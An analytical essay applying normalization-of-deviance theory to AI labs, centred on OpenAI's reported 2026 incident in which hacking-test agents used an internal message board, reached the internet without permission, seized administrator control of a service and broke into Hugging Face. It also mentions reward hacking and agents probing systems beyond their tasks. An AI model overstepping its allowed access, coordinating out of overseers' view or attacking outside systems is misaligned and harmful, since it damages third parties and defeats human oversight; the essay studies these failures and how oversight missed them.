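In ordinary software practice, engineers go on to the next stage of a deployment unless something breaks. Barkett and colleagues think this repeats NASA's mistake, because stopping requires evidence of failure. They want each stage to require positive evidence of safety instead, and someone other than the people shipping the product to have the authority to stop. That would be needlessly slow for a website change, which engineers can usually reverse. It makes more sense for an AI model whose worst failures might be rare,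 slow to appear or impossible to undo. The hard part is deciding what would count as positive evidence, which is why they put so much weight on interpretability.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge having no "smoking gun". Investigators usually get the full record only after a disaster. It is often unclear whether an AI model's strange behavior is a warning or just how the model works, whereas an O-ring can be measured. People at AI labs also know far more about these risks than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same, but admit this is easier to assert than to verify. They also concede that they treat companies and governments too much alike.

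They write that the departures and the changes to labs' safety policies would look the same if the labs were simply learning. To tell the difference, they propose that researchers collect every version of each lab's safety policy and compare the changes with outside events. If a lab is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety and make its thresholds stronger or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, the revisions should instead follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive.

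This is a good idea, but timing alone won't settle much. If rival labs released an important model once a month on average, at random times, a policy revision made for unrelated reasons would still have about a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of coming within a month after a release. New safety findings appear often too, so most revisions would closely follow both. Researchers would also need to know what a lab's own staff had found before each revision, and who in the company had heard about it.

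## Where the accounts disagree, tested on OpenAI's missed warnings

Writers who use the concept of normalization of deviance disagree about what goes wrong, whether departing from a rule is bad at all, and whether anyone can recognize the pattern before an accident. OpenAI's handling of early warnings about its agents in May and June 2026 is a useful test of their accounts because the company has published dates and admitted mistakes.

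### Broken rules or a moving baseline

Luu and Banja mostly describe people who know a rule and skip it. The obvious remedy is to enforce the rule, as Microsoft did when it changed its release tools after an engineer skipped a staged deploy. Like Vaughan, Barkett and colleagues think an organization can drift while obeying its rules, and they doubt that new rules, compliance requirements or accountability mechanisms will be enough on their own.

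NASA had signed the waivers its procedures required, so better enforcement would not have grounded Challenger. Someone needed to compare the O-ring damage with what engineers had originally expected. In Banja's operating room, everyone already knew the instrument was no longer sterile, so a comparison like that would have been useless. Somebody needed to make the surgeon stop and take a clean one.

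The two accounts overlap more than Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They write that by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, what operators did differed widely from the plant's formal procedures. That is rule-breaking of the kind Luu describes, although they argue that normalization works through rule-following. A shortcut can also begin as a violation and become the rule once a manager writes it into the procedures. An auditor who checks only for compliance would then report an improvement, even though the work was just as dangerous.

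Enforcement can decay too. One forum commenter described how software projects at the same company could look identical on paper, with the same written practices and the same tools for checking them, even though one team had turned off the error messages.

### When the departure is sensible

A commenter on the forum post about personal habits and community norms objected to the word "deviance" because it implies that the original rule was correct. The commenter thought this was rarely true, since most rules ignore many common situations and are not the best choice even in the situations they cover. People who depart from such a rule may be improving on it.

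Another commenter imagined a hospital with too few staff to treat every patient and complete all the paperwork. The doctors reasonably leave some fields blank. If a patient then comes to harm, investigators may decide that the doctors had normalized deviance and look no further, although short staffing caused the omissions. Whoever set the staffing levels would then escape blame, and one unlucky doctor might be punished for something that practically everyone did.

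A third person accepted the doctors' choice in an emergency, but warned that a hospital that is always short of staff has chosen to treat more patients at a lower standard of care, and needs to realize this. A reader of Vaughan's book added that organizations learn from experience much as NASA drifted, so forbidding all departures from the standard would be a mistake. The reader advised organizations not to let an exception become the norm, and to judge the next one against the original standard.

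That is good advice if the original standard was sound. If it wasn't, the organization should change it openly and explain why, because granting the same exception forever teaches people that the rules are optional. The objection about blame is harder to answer, though it applies less to Luu's essay than to most, because Luu traces much bad practice to what companies reward.

AI labs have good reasons for some of their departures. OpenAI explained in a technical report on August 26, 2026, that it ran its hacking tests without the safeguards on its commercial products because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Hacking tests are also supposed to produce hacking attempts, so staff who see an agent probing a network must decide whether it is misbehaving or doing the task. But the case for removing the safeguards depended on the agents being confined, so it no longer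 held once staff saw agents reach the internet without permission.

### A pattern found after disasters

Barkett and colleagues cite a review by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) to show that drift is common. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* covers 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, it found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in all these industries. They take this to suggest that drift comes from managing risk under competitive pressure, whatever the industry.

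A qualitative review can show that researchers in different fields recognize the same pattern, and it can help explain how the pattern develops. The University of Aberdeen says the doctoral project that included the review produced a new conceptual framework, but that there is still little comprehensive research on why and how normalization develops in the energy industry. Predicting accidents would require different evidence, because researchers would have to count the organizations that drifted and had no accident, as well as the careful ones that had one.

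Suppose that ten organizations out of 1,000 have a disaster in a given year, and investigators find that nine of the ten had drifted. If 900 of the 1,000 had drifted, the risk was 1% both for those that had (9 in 900) and for those that had not (1 in 100), so drift made no difference. If only 500 had drifted, the risk was 1.8% for those that had and 0.2% for those that had not, or nine times as high with drift. Investigators who study only the disasters cannot tell these two situations apart. If drift occurs in nearly every organization, as Barkett and colleagues believe, then finding it in one is little help in predicting whether that one will fail.

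A better argument for prediction doesn't depend on counting. An organization that loosens its standard after every success, and never tightens it, will continue until something fails. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar argument after resigning in October 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, which Bloomberg covered in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error". In a longer extract in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as AI systems become more capable.

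Robinson's argument predicts that failures will happen, but it can't be used to identify the warning that comes before one. It also fits poorly with normalization of deviance, because a company that openly chooses to find problems and then fix them is following its own standard, even if that standard is unwise.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They had been leaving each other messages on an internal service since May, and some of OpenAI's staff had noticed. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

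| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was "not required" |
| July 5 | An outage of the internal service, and signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed testing on July 7 |
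| July 19–20 | Another alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents got back onto the internet on July 8, a day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

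OpenAI published two judgements of its own conduct on August 26. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Only the blog post admits fault, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted just the report's milder wording.

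Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives a broader warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on the tests in which the attack began, so the employees' concern seems to have been justified.

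Release dates can't explain everything, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part too.

### Did deviance become normal?

OpenAI's missed warnings are normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense only if OpenAI had a standard for stopping, repeatedly departed from it, accepted each departure, and changed what it considered normal as a result.

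OpenAI clearly had a standard for the agents, since it had denied them internet access for many tasks. It is less clear that staff had a standard for when to stop a test. The company already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents and a policy on dangerous capabilities. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. But an on-call engineer can't tell from a policy on pausing a model's development whether to end one test on a Saturday such as June 27. OpenAI has now promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that staff were unsure under the old rules.

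If the standard was that agents must stay isolated, staff knowingly let a test that violated it continue on June 27, and may have done the same in late May. The restart on July 7 was different because OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about and apparently thought it had fixed the problem. Two or three decisions in six weeks are a short series compared with more than four years of O-ring damage.

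The June 27 decision looks most like Vaughan's cycle, since staff received a signal, investigated it and let the work go on. But on July 5, responders shut the service down. Agents had also been using a German wiki, where moderators began deleting their pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that this activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organizations linked to OpenAI. Outside researchers inferred that employees had found out about the activity and stopped it. If the researchers are right, at least some people at OpenAI did not regard this behavior as normal.

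The evidence is weakest for the claim that the baseline moved, meaning that an earlier acceptance made a later one easier. This could have happened if, for example, the responders on June 27 had reasoned that colleagues saw the same thing in May and no harm came of it, but OpenAI has not said whether they knew what those colleagues had seen. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board, so they can't have treated it as a precedent.

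Their ignorance is a good example of structural secrecy. Eight days earlier, on-call staff had traced an alert to that same message board, but the news did not reach the leaders who needed it. There is no sign that anyone hid it. Production pressure better explains the episode with the employees' emails, which did reach top executives, who put the schedule first.

What staff considered normal may also have shifted without leaving a record. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as a common and long-standing problem. People who often see agents cheat may stop asking what another example means. Only after the attack did OpenAI go back through its records and find that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one training run. Staff could therefore have become used to individual cases without realizing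 that they were becoming more frequent.

Since the attack, OpenAI has tightened its standard for the most severe alerts, and it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27 if OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. They would also count tightening a rule in response to new safety information as a sign of learning, though OpenAI did so only after the damage had occurred.

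### Simpler explanations

OpenAI may just have handled its alerts badly. Employees saw forbidden behavior about six weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI therefore lost far more time by failing to act on what employees had noticed than by lacking an automatic alarm.

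A responder can make a bad decision the first time, without any gradual change in standards. To tell a mistake from a habit, investigators would need to know how on-call staff had treated similar alerts in earlier months. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior, but only from July 7 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review did not cover the warnings in May and June.

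Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. If only one in 200 alerts from a hacking test comes before a serious incident, stopping for all 200 would mean 199 needless interruptions. This is a fair defense of someone who glances at an alert and moves on, but a weaker defense of the decision on June 27, when responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. The team that saw agents on the internet in May didn't need hindsight to recognize a problem either, because OpenAI had forbidden agents from being there.

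Alternatively, OpenAI's precautions may never have been good enough, in which case there was no earlier standard to drift from. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) come close to this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly, while security practitioners mostly see companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately. They think that known methods of AI control (security measures for AI agents) would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will need methods nobody has developed yet.

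They want companies to invest in control research, turn existing techniques into usable tools, and reorganize so that staff use those tools. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to end the habit of moving fast and breaking things. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still testing a model.

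Events at other labs give this view some support. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, within weeks of the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Similar failures at three companies suggest that the whole industry had invested too little in control, and are harder to explain by slipping habits at OpenAI alone. Barkett and colleagues could reply that a young industry's common practice becomes its baseline, so all three might have drifted together. But they could only have drifted from an earlier, stricter practice, and nobody has shown that there was one.

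Kapoor and Narayanan also find the timing somewhat reassuring. Rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their actions, which gives society a chance to react. But people inside OpenAI had a chance to react in late May and again on June 27, and the tests continued until July 20, apart from a brief interruption for repairs.
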